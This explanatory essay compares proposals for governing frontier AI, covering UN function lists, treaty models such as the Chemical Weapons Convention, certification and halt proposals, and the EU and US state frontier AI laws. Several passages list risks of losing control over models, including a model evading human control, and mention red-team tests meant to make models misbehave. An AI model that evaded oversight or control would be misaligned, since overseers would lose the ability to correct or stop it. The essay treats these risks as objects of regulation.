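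The word "binding" matters because it marks Jacobson's distinction between declaring standards and creating rules. Under the heading, the UN AI Advisory Body says only that it cannot rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and adds that non-binding norms could also play an important role. The press release therefore overstates the function. Elsewhere in the interim report, though, the Advisory Body maintains that self-regulation is not enough and that member states need to enforce binding norms so that public interests prevail over private ones.

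According to the interim report, an international regime "should carry out at least the following functions" if it is to govern AI properly for humanity. This makes the functions requirements, which is a stronger claim than Ho and colleagues make. But the claim is hard to test because the goal is so broad. It includes spreading the benefits of AI and advancing the UN's development goals as well as preventing harm. A regime that never helped anyone to train engineers would not perform the fifth function, but it might still stop a dangerous release. Achieving everything the Advisory Body hopes for is likely to require more functions than safety alone.

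The list came from a survey of research and a comparison of nine existing initiatives, among them the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures on AI services. The Advisory Body also looked at eleven international institutions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the IPCC. GPD and ECNL fault the Advisory Body for not evaluating how effective these institutions are or how well their models would protect human rights in AI governance. This is a serious gap in an argument based on functions, because the IAEA's example shows only that an international body can monitor compliance. A designer also needs to know how well the IAEA's arrangement works and whether AI is similar enough to nuclear energy for the same arrangement to work there.

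A table in the interim report lists fifteen subfunctions, with an estimate of how long each would take to set up. Six, including scientific assessment and convening governments, would take six to twelve months. Another five, such as setting standards and building countries' capacity, would take one to two years. Negotiating norms would take two to three years, and enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take more than three. The functions that would constrain a developer most directly would therefore come last, although the dangers may not arrive in that order.

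The subfunctions also show how loose the list's categories are. The UN AI Advisory Body links enforcement to the sixth function, on risks and emergencies, rather than the seventh, on compliance. The diagram that summarises the list labels the sixth function "reporting and peer review", without mentioning emergencies. Someone designing an institution from the diagram could easily leave out an emergency service that the full text calls for.

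The interim report is a little more specific than most lists about who should carry out the functions. International organisations, governments and companies would have the main responsibility, and academics and civil society would gather evidence and hold them to account. The Advisory Body put off deciding how to divide responsibility among them.

### What became of the seven functions

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reprints the diagram but describes the functions as ones that "might be pursued" internationally. The passage omits the earlier claim about what a regime should do "at least". People who commented on the interim report largely agreed that the world needed the functions, and asked for more on governing data. However, the Advisory Body also reports feedback that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require states to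 agree treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to perform these functions.

The final report's seven recommendations are:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a policy dialogue, held twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network for developing countries' AI capacity;
- a global fund for AI;
- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI;
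- a small AI office within the UN Secretariat.

These proposals cover most of the original functions. The panel would assess where AI is heading, the dialogue would help make national approaches compatible, and the standards exchange would help with harmonisation. The network, fund and data framework would support the use of AI for development. Risk monitoring and emergency coordination were reduced to one item on the dialogue's agenda, the voluntary sharing of information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's agencies, and none of the proposals would provide for checking compliance.

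The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference invited it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. It decided against recommending one, although some international and civil-society organisations had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". It cites the lack of a case for strong powers and member states' lack of appetite for an expensive organisation, and writes that it considered what could realistically be achieved within a year.

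Political support shaped the institutions as much as the functions did, as Ougaard's point about bargaining power would lead one to expect. One could defend the UN AI Advisory Body on the grounds that a small office that exists is more useful than a powerful agency that states refuse to create, but states' unwillingness to pay for monitoring is no evidence that the world can manage without it. The Advisory Body itself allows that more serious risks might call for an institution with powers of verification and enforcement, and warns that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late.

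### Where other proposals cluster

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, each with its own function:

- building scientific consensus;
- building political consensus and setting norms;
- coordinating policy and regulation;
- enforcing standards or restrictions;
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies;
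- conducting joint research;
- distributing benefits or access.

They found proposals for enforcement "particularly widespread", and many of these are for some version of an IAEA for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a system. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency that would have to approve both deployments and large training runs. Many writers would rather use existing forums, such as the G20, to build political consensus.

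The proposals therefore cluster around the functions for which the UN body thought nobody had yet made the case. Both accounts could be right, because a writer can propose a strong agency without showing that states would accept it. The number of such proposals is weak evidence that the agency would work, partly because so many borrow from the same example. Maas and Villalobos also reviewed only proposals for new institutions. They set aside approaches that rely on national laws with effects abroad, or that apply or adapt existing international law, so their sample can't show that most experts think new institutions are necessary.

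It is also unclear how well the IAEA example fits. The UN AI Advisory Body objects that nuclear technology involves particular materials and well-defined processes, largely controlled by states, whereas AI has a very wide range of uses and much of it is in private hands. The IAEA's bargain also concerned weapons that were expensive to build and difficult to hide, and AI weapons may be neither. These objections are stronger for the use of AI than for the training of frontier models, which requires expensive chips in large data centres. An agency might be able to find and inspect those data centres even if it could never track everyone who uses a model.

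Proposals for the same function can also differ over whom an institution would govern. According to Maas and Villalobos, one group of writers would have an international organisation certify whether states' own oversight of AI meets international standards. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, proposed a global body for generative AI that could make decisions binding on companies, require changes to a model or halt its use. Both proposals include consequences for failing to meet requirements, but a developer would answer to its own government under the first and to an international body under the second.

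### The AI lists beside Rosenau's

The two AI lists overlap with each other much more than with Rosenau's four needs. Some entries in the table below are only partial matches, because Rosenau described what a system does for itself, while the AI lists mostly describe services to the world.

| Rosenau's need | Ho and colleagues | UN AI Advisory Body |
|---|---|---|
| Cope with external challenges | Controlling inputs and building consensus on risks, in part | Assessing AI's direction; monitoring risks and coordinating emergency response |
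| Keep members' conflicts from tearing the system apart | No separate function; monitoring compliance may reassure rivals | No separate function; the text on compliance mentions settling disputes |
| Procure resources | None for the regime itself | None for the regime itself |
| Frame goals and policies | Building consensus; setting norms and standards | Making governance efforts compatible; harmonising standards; negotiating norms |
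| No close counterpart in Rosenau | Safety research; developing AI; distributing access; supporting implementation; monitoring compliance | Facilitating the use of AI; collaborating on talent, computing power and data; compliance and accountability |

The clearest omission from both lists is obtaining the money, staff and model access that the regime itself would need, although both include giving people access to AI or computing power. The UN AI Advisory Body did ask during its consultations what kind of financing would be necessary. Chowdhury proposes that AI companies pay for the global body through funds with no conditions attached. This might protect the body's independence, though companies could still threaten to stop paying.

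Both lists also lack a separate function for managing conflict among members. The interim report mentions dispute resolution only within other functions, as one of the supports that developers and users of AI need, as an idea borrowed from the World Trade Organization, and as part of enforcement. Ho and colleagues discuss geopolitical rivalry as a problem that monitoring may help with, but monitoring can also start disputes. If inspectors accuse a country's leading developer of hiding a training run, the regime needs a way to decide who is right before that country leaves.

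Because of these gaps, an institution could provide for every function on either AI list and still be poorly equipped to survive. This doesn't refute the lists, which were meant to identify useful work, and a designer could fill the gaps by adding a budget and a tribunal. Rosenau's list has the opposite weakness, because an institution could meet all four of his needs without ever checking a model.

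### Functions with and without an international body

International institutions now cover several of the functions. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel produces assessments that inform policy without prescribing it, and published a preliminary report in July 2026. Governments and other participants held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the same month. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI.

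The panel and the Dialogue correspond to the first two recommendations in the Advisory Body's final report. They provide for assessing where AI is heading and, in part, for making national rules compatible. In Jacobson's terms, the panel's work is informational. The Dialogue can help governments agree on norms, but it can't make binding rules or supervise compliance with them.

There were already enough organisations setting AI standards. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, by June 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the International Organization for Standardization with the International Electrotechnical Commission had published 117 standards related to AI. Yet they had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The missing function was harmonisation, which counting organisations would not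 have revealed.

The main new arrangement for serious incidents is between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

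A channel of this kind fits Keohane's account well because it gives each government information it could not easily get alone. That information might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. However, the channel covers only part of the UN's sixth function, because other countries are not party to it and it provides no capacity to respond. Each government can also share only what it knows, which depends on whether it requires developers to report incidents.

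As of early October 2026, no international body open to all states appears to perform the following functions for frontier AI:

- **Monitoring compliance.** No such body inspects or audits developers against agreed international safety standards.
- **Enforcement.** No such body can penalise a developer or halt a release.
- **Emergency response.** No such body maintains the shared response capacity, including "off-switches", that the interim report describes.
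- **Controlling inputs.** Countries restrict the sale of chips through their own export controls, sometimes in coordination. Ho and colleagues cite the American, Japanese and Dutch controls on sales to China.
- **Joint safety research and development.** Government institutes cooperate on testing, but there is no international laboratory on the scale of CERN.

Some of these functions may not need an international body. A national regulator can audit a company, and the EU already enforces rules in its member states. Some developers are therefore already monitored, but coverage depends on where a company operates and how willing the authorities there are to act. When risks cross borders, people in one country may depend on a regulator in another that has no duty to protect them.

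### One central body or several

If states wanted to fill the gaps, they could create one body for most of the functions or divide the work among several. The UN AI Advisory Body leaned towards the first option in one passage of its interim report, calling for a new organisational structure to take on coordination and supervision, though as part of a network. The final report proposes a lighter network, with the AI office as the "glue".

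One argument for a central body is that separate initiatives leave countries out and may produce incompatible rules. The UN AI Advisory Body examined seven non-UN international AI initiatives and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. A single body with universal membership would include those 118 countries and make it harder for a government to pick the most lenient forum and claim that its companies met international standards.

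A central body can also offer the benefits of one function in return for compliance with another. The IAEA helped states develop peaceful nuclear energy and checked that they were not using it for weapons, so states gained something by accepting limits. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to frontier AI could encourage states to join a governance regime. This bargain is harder to arrange if unconnected organisations provide access and carry out inspections, because the access provider may keep supplying a country that has turned inspectors away.

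Mitrany's reasoning supports creating several bodies. Functions differ in who needs to take part, and a body that includes everyone may move too slowly for some of them. Maas and Villalobos report the concern that forums with a very broad membership agree only on what their least willing members will accept. They also report the counterargument that leaving out a country such as China could make a regime ineffective. With separate bodies, membership can differ by task. Every country can take part in scientific assessment from the start, while the few states that host frontier developers or make advanced chips agree on inspections.

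Science is also easier to trust when the people assessing a risk don't decide what to do about it. The IPCC tries to stay neutral on policy for this reason. If the same organisation wrote the scientific reports and punished violations, a government facing punishment would have a motive to attack the science. Some overlap between institutions can still be useful. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, began before the UN panel. Two independent assessments can expose each other's mistakes, but they compete for the same experts, and smaller countries may not have enough officials to follow both.

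Separate institutions are easiest to justify for gathering knowledge, where disagreement can improve the result. They are hardest to justify for monitoring, because a gap between two bodies' mandates can let a developer avoid scrutiny. However, a central monitoring body would need powers that states have so far had little interest in granting. Civil aviation offers a compromise. The UN AI Advisory Body observes that national authorities apply the international norms of civil aviation and that no central body handles compliance. This was possible because aviation had a well-established network of national regulators and because people can usually tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. Civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are much harder to tell apart, and many countries would have to build a regulator before they could join such a network.

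## The view that duties reach developers only through states

Civil aviation relies on national authorities, and many lawyers and AI researchers regard this as the normal pattern for any danger that crosses borders. On this view, the functions of an international regime belong to states, which promise one another to perform them. A company's duty is then state-mediated, meaning that it exists because the company's state has promised other states to impose it.

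### Why the functions would belong to states

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a company can't ratify or withdraw from one. International criminal law is an exception because it applies directly to individuals, and so is deep seabed exploration, where companies sign contracts with an international authority. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes national law, but a clause addressed to "each State Party" still doesn't specify the steps a company must take.

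States also have powers that companies lack, such as searching premises, revoking licences and imprisoning people. A developer can't make its rivals stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that companies that fear the technology they are racing to build have a collective action problem, since each falls behind if it stops alone. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that is roughly right, only a rule that covers every company would work, and only states acting together could make one.

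The political argument for this view is that voters can remove a government that chooses badly but can't remove the people who run a company. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, find that a small number of people in a handful of companies are making choices that may affect everyone, including whether to build systems that far surpass human abilities. The argument is weaker for governments that don't answer to voters.

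### How states answer for what companies do

International law does not usually treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of its state, but it does require states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states. This duty is called due diligence. In the 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, and its final award in 1941 set limits on the smelter's emissions.

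Due diligence is judged by a state's efforts, not the result. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a private company to mine the ocean floor must have suitable laws and enforce them, with greater care for riskier activities. If the state does this and the company still causes damage, the state is not liable. By the same standard, a government that ignored known dangers in its AI developers' work might breach its duty, while one that licensed and inspected the developers might not, even after a disaster. The standard is flexible, but it doesn't specify what a developer must do.

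The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whoever carries them out, and on the usual reading a state can't escape that responsibility by showing that it took care. Companies may operate in space, but only with the "authorization and continuing supervision" of the appropriate state. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies too.

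Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify what a company must do to get authorisation, so national regulators decide. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it doubted that anyone could track objects so small. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. It had broken American rules that were one of the ways the United States met its obligation under Article VI.

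The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, gives states even more freedom. Each member must address the risks from private companies' AI, but it may do so either by applying the convention's obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

### From a ban on chemical weapons to one company's form

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, is much more detailed. Suppose an American plant makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year. Manufacturers use phosgene to make common plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The convention lists it in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that could serve as weapons, or help to make them, but that industry also produces in large quantities.

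The function is to keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. So far, nobody in particular has to do anything about the plant.

The convention assigns the work to states. Each member must forbid anyone on its territory to make chemical weapons and must set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body in The Hague. Under the convention's verification annex, a state must declare every site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year, or that is expected to do so in the next. The declaration of past production is due within 90 days of the end of the year. It includes the operator's name, the site's address, the purpose of production and the range within which the amount falls, which for this plant is 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

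The United States owes that declaration, but the plant's owner does not until national law requires it. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department issued regulations at the end of 1999. For more than two years before the regulations, the United States owed the OPCW declarations that no American company had a duty to supply. The regulations required the company to file its figures with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security by 28 February, about a month before the government's deadline. The act set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for failing to keep or submit the required records and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection.

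The last step is inspection. The plant makes more than 200 tonnes, so the OPCW may select it for a routine visit. The inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice and normally have up to 24 hours on site. They compare production with the declaration and look for signs of more dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. If the owner refuses entry, American officials have to get a warrant. A plant making 150 tonnes would have to declare its production but would not face these routine inspections. One making 25 tonnes would not have to declare its production, though the ban on weapons would still apply.

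| Step | Who must act | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Nobody in particular | A purpose: keeping industrial chemicals out of weapons | Who does what, and when |
| Convention | The state | The list of chemicals, the 30-tonne threshold and the 90-day deadline | How the state gets the figures |
| National law | The company | The office, the date, the records and the penalties | What the plant made |
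| Declaration | The company, then the state | The site's production and its purpose | Whether the figures are true |
| Inspection | The OPCW, with the state's help | A check on sites above 200 tonnes | What states do about a violation |

The 30-tonne figure, like the details of the aviation rules, doesn't follow from the function. Negotiators had to weigh the danger of missing a plant against the burden on an industry with many harmless plants. Most of the technical detail also comes from the convention, and national law makes it binding on the company. This supports the view that states can write precise duties for companies through a treaty, at least when they know what to count.

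### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of international standards.

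The pressure would come from trade. Certified countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. A country might have to adopt these restrictions to gain a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Here the penalty would apply automatically, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid imposing it.

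States would therefore perform most of the functions. They would pass the laws, license and monitor companies, punish violations and control trade. The organisation would set the standards and audit the states, and would monitor companies itself only if their government asked it to. Such monitoring could help countries that can't afford a regulator of their own.

In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer would need a licence to train or release a model that used more than about 10^24 operations. It would have to tell its national regulator beforehand about its planned training method, data and hardware, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report any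 customer training a frontier model.

The proposal doesn't depend on a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that the organisation would not need special legal powers, because countries would want to keep their access to markets. A government might therefore license its developers without having promised to do so. The developers' duty would then result from pressure by other states, but it would not be state-mediated in the strict sense.

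Some evidence suggests that trade pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a study, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But officials can turn away an aircraft where it lands, whereas a product designed with the help of an uncertified model may show no sign of it, and anyone may be able to use the model online. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development. Two of their paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from consistent rules across its markets, though so would many smaller companies.

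### An American and Chinese agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. They think superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. The halt might last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the regime and form its first executive council. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring, and both countries would run their own checks. Every member state would have to locate its AI chips, track new ones, stop banned training and research, and set up an agency to penalise violators. Scher and colleagues cite the American law on chemical weapons as a precedent for imposing such rules on private industry. An earlier draft, *An international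 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Once a state had put the agreement into its own law, a developer there would have to:

- refrain from training any model with more than 10^24 operations, or further training an existing model with more than 10^23;
- submit its code, data and plans for any training run above 10^22 operations, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors;
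- keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s in a declared and monitored facility;
- stop research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- allow its employees to report violations without punishment.

The developer could keep its chips and go on running its existing models. But it would have to give up frontier training, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit of 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Trager and colleagues use the same threshold, but they would require a licence for training at that level rather than prohibit it.

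The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because an unmonitored group of chips could do small training runs but would struggle to do a banned one. On fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. However, the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 operations could produce what once took nine times as many. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

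The case for the draft depends on a halt being better than the alternatives. It starts from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues for the danger far more fully than for a treaty as the best remedy or for enacting one now. Scher and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as a short pause or better defences, but most of their replies are brief.

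They also depart from the state-centred view in one footnote, where they suggest that states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. International law would then bind those researchers directly.

### States that stay out and states that look away

One objection to both proposals is that some states will not join. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The convention is still useful, because one outsider's chemical weapons don't cancel the benefit of other states' restraint. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that nearly every country has joined might not be enough.

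The certification scheme would cut outsiders off from markets and chips. This could work well against a small country that needs both, but much less well against the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version of their scheme could unravel if a few key markets left. Scher and colleagues start with the two strongest countries and expect most others to follow. Members could impose export bans and sanctions on countries that refused, and ultimately disrupt their AI development. The draft invokes the right of self-defence to justify acting before anyone has built a superintelligence. Lawyers disagree about how early that right applies, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. Supporters can reply that the alternative is worse, but this will persuade only those who already accept their estimate of the danger.

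States that do join may protect their own companies. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A government could be even more protective of a leading AI developer, because the company may matter to both its economy and its armed forces.

The usual reply is to have someone else check. Hans Blix, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, whose notice might be more credible than one from the building's owner. Under the certification scheme, though, outsiders would normally inspect the regulator, not the developer, so a government would have some room to hide a company's failings. The MIRI draft is stricter at declared sites, where inspectors from a rival country would have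 strong reason to look closely. It is weaker at suspected secret sites, because an inspection there would need the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council.

### Treaties are slow, and companies know more

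The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force, and the United States issued its regulations for companies even later. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months.

Some proposals would let states move faster. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that states first agree on a general convention and then add protocols on urgent problems, starting with a small group of countries. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a training threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The certification scheme might avoid a treaty altogether, and Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle its structure within six months of a summit. Three years after they published the proposal, states had not created the organisation.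 Political agreement seems to be a bigger obstacle than the treaty form.

*International AI Institutions* reports that American policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding international agreements. These may be quicker, but they give a state no legal obligation to pass on to companies. A state can also impose duties on companies through its own legislation, as California has done, without having promised anything to other states.

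The hardest objection to answer is that companies know more than their regulators. Officials knew what phosgene could do, and plants could measure how much they made. But Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what an AI model will be able to do before its developer trains it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, and limit computation instead only because regulators can measure it.

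A developer may also know that the count has become misleading. Trager and colleagues consider an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. A model trained with 10^23 operations could match one that used to need 10^24, but would not require a licence until someone lowered the threshold. The developer would be reluctant to reveal its discovery to an international body, where rivals might learn of it. It might tell its own government, which could recommend a lower threshold to other countries without explaining why. This is a good reason to put national regulators between developers and international bodies.

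Regulating developers through states works only if governments learn about the risks. A law can require a developer to hand over its code, but officials may not recognise an important advance in it, and they can't write a rule about a danger that nobody has described to them. Due diligence doesn't solve this problem, because a state's responsibility generally depends on what it knew or should have known. A developer could keep quiet about a risk without breaking any rule, even if its government had taken every reasonable precaution.

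## The view that developers can be given the duties directly

A law, a code or a company's own pledge can also place a duty directly on the company, without an underlying international obligation. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted direct duties for frontier developers.

### The case from control

The main argument for putting duties on the company is that it controls nearly every step at which someone could prevent harm. It decides when to train a model, what to test it for, when to release it and who can access its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Access matters because anyone who copies the weights has the model. If an inspector first sees a model on its release date, the company has already made most of these decisions.

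In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why those early steps matter. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing it. A developer can also lose control of a model altogether. In February 2023, for example, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

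Control shows who can act, but the argument also needs an assignment rule, a principle for deciding which actor must perform a function. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a well-known one in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A developer can test its own model more cheaply than anyone else, and it also profits from the release. The rule works well for testing and security but badly for other functions, because a developer can't inspect its rivals' models or punish rivals for neglecting safety.

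Anderljung and colleagues wrote when no jurisdiction had a law aimed at frontier developers. They proposed three "building blocks" for one:

- **Setting standards**, through a process that includes companies, academics and consumer representatives.
- **Giving regulators visibility**, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Ensuring compliance**, by means ranging from voluntary certificates to fines and licences.

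This is a list of functions similar to those for international institutions, but for a national regime that governs companies. Like the other lists, it leaves most of the details open. Anderljung and colleagues come closer to stating duties in a second list, which sets out minimum standards for developers. Developers should assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, base the decision to release it on the results, and keep monitoring it after release. These standards specify who should do what, but not by when or which office they should report to.

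Seven of the paper's twenty-four authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper states that not every author endorsed every claim. The proposals would have put new burdens on those companies but might also have helped them, since a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, and none of the four jurisdictions has adopted licensing for frontier models.

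### Who performs each function under the new laws

The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply, and includes a chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

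California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds: 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its main duties during 2027 and 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect includes every major developer in the world. A government with a large market can therefore bind foreign companies that want to sell there without needing a treaty.

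The table shows who performs each function for the largest developers. "State" includes the European Commission.

| Function | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the state can run its own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Set risk thresholds | Developer; the state can object | Developer | Developer | Developer |
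| Secure models | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Disclose | Developer, mainly to the state | Developer, to the public and the state | Developer, to the public and the state | Developer, to the public and the state |
| Submit to audit | No yearly audit; the state can investigate | No required audit; a developer may hire an auditor | No required audit | Auditor, whom the developer hires each year from 2028 |
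| Enforce | State | State | State | State |

**Assessing risk.** The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. The code adds four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators too, with exceptions such as when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

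The states require less detail. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The Act therefore specifies which disasters count but lets the developer decide how to assess whether a model could cause one.

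The same division applies to risk thresholds. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model would let a complete novice make a biological weapon with no other help. A model could fall well short of that and still save a trained biologist months of work. In Illinois, the developer would comply as long as it published this threshold, explained its approach and kept to it. In the EU, a signatory must justify the level of risk it accepts, and the Commission can demand further safeguards.

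The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Disclosure is less reassuring for safety, because an investor who misjudges a company loses their own money, while most of the people a dangerous model might harm never chose to use it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

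All four jurisdictions leave developers to secure their own models. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the buildings and machines that hold it. Illinois asks developers to describe how they stop insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. A government may know more than a company about foreign spies, so the two could usefully share this function.

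**Disclosing.** Developers in the EU send their most detailed reports to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and publish summaries where needed to reduce the risk. The states rely more on public reports. In Illinois, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, as in California. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. All four jurisdictions also require developers to report serious incidents.

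Disclosure is more useful if employees can report what the company leaves out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. California's law does, and Illinois's goes further. Large developers in Illinois must let employees report dangers anonymously within the company, and must update those employees monthly and directors quarterly. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general.

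**Enforcing.** No developer enforces the rules against itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model. In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The version of Illinois's SB 315 that the Senate passed allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and far less for the leading developers. Such fines are unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn billions from an early release, though the publicity might.

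### Private and mixed arrangements

Several of these legal duties began as voluntary promises. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, setting out which dangerous capabilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. California then required large developers to have a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own commitments can now be breaking the law.

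The company still writes its own commitments and can change them. In Illinois, a developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement discourages companies from quietly weakening their commitments, but it may also discourage them from making ambitious ones, since each added commitment is another they could violate.

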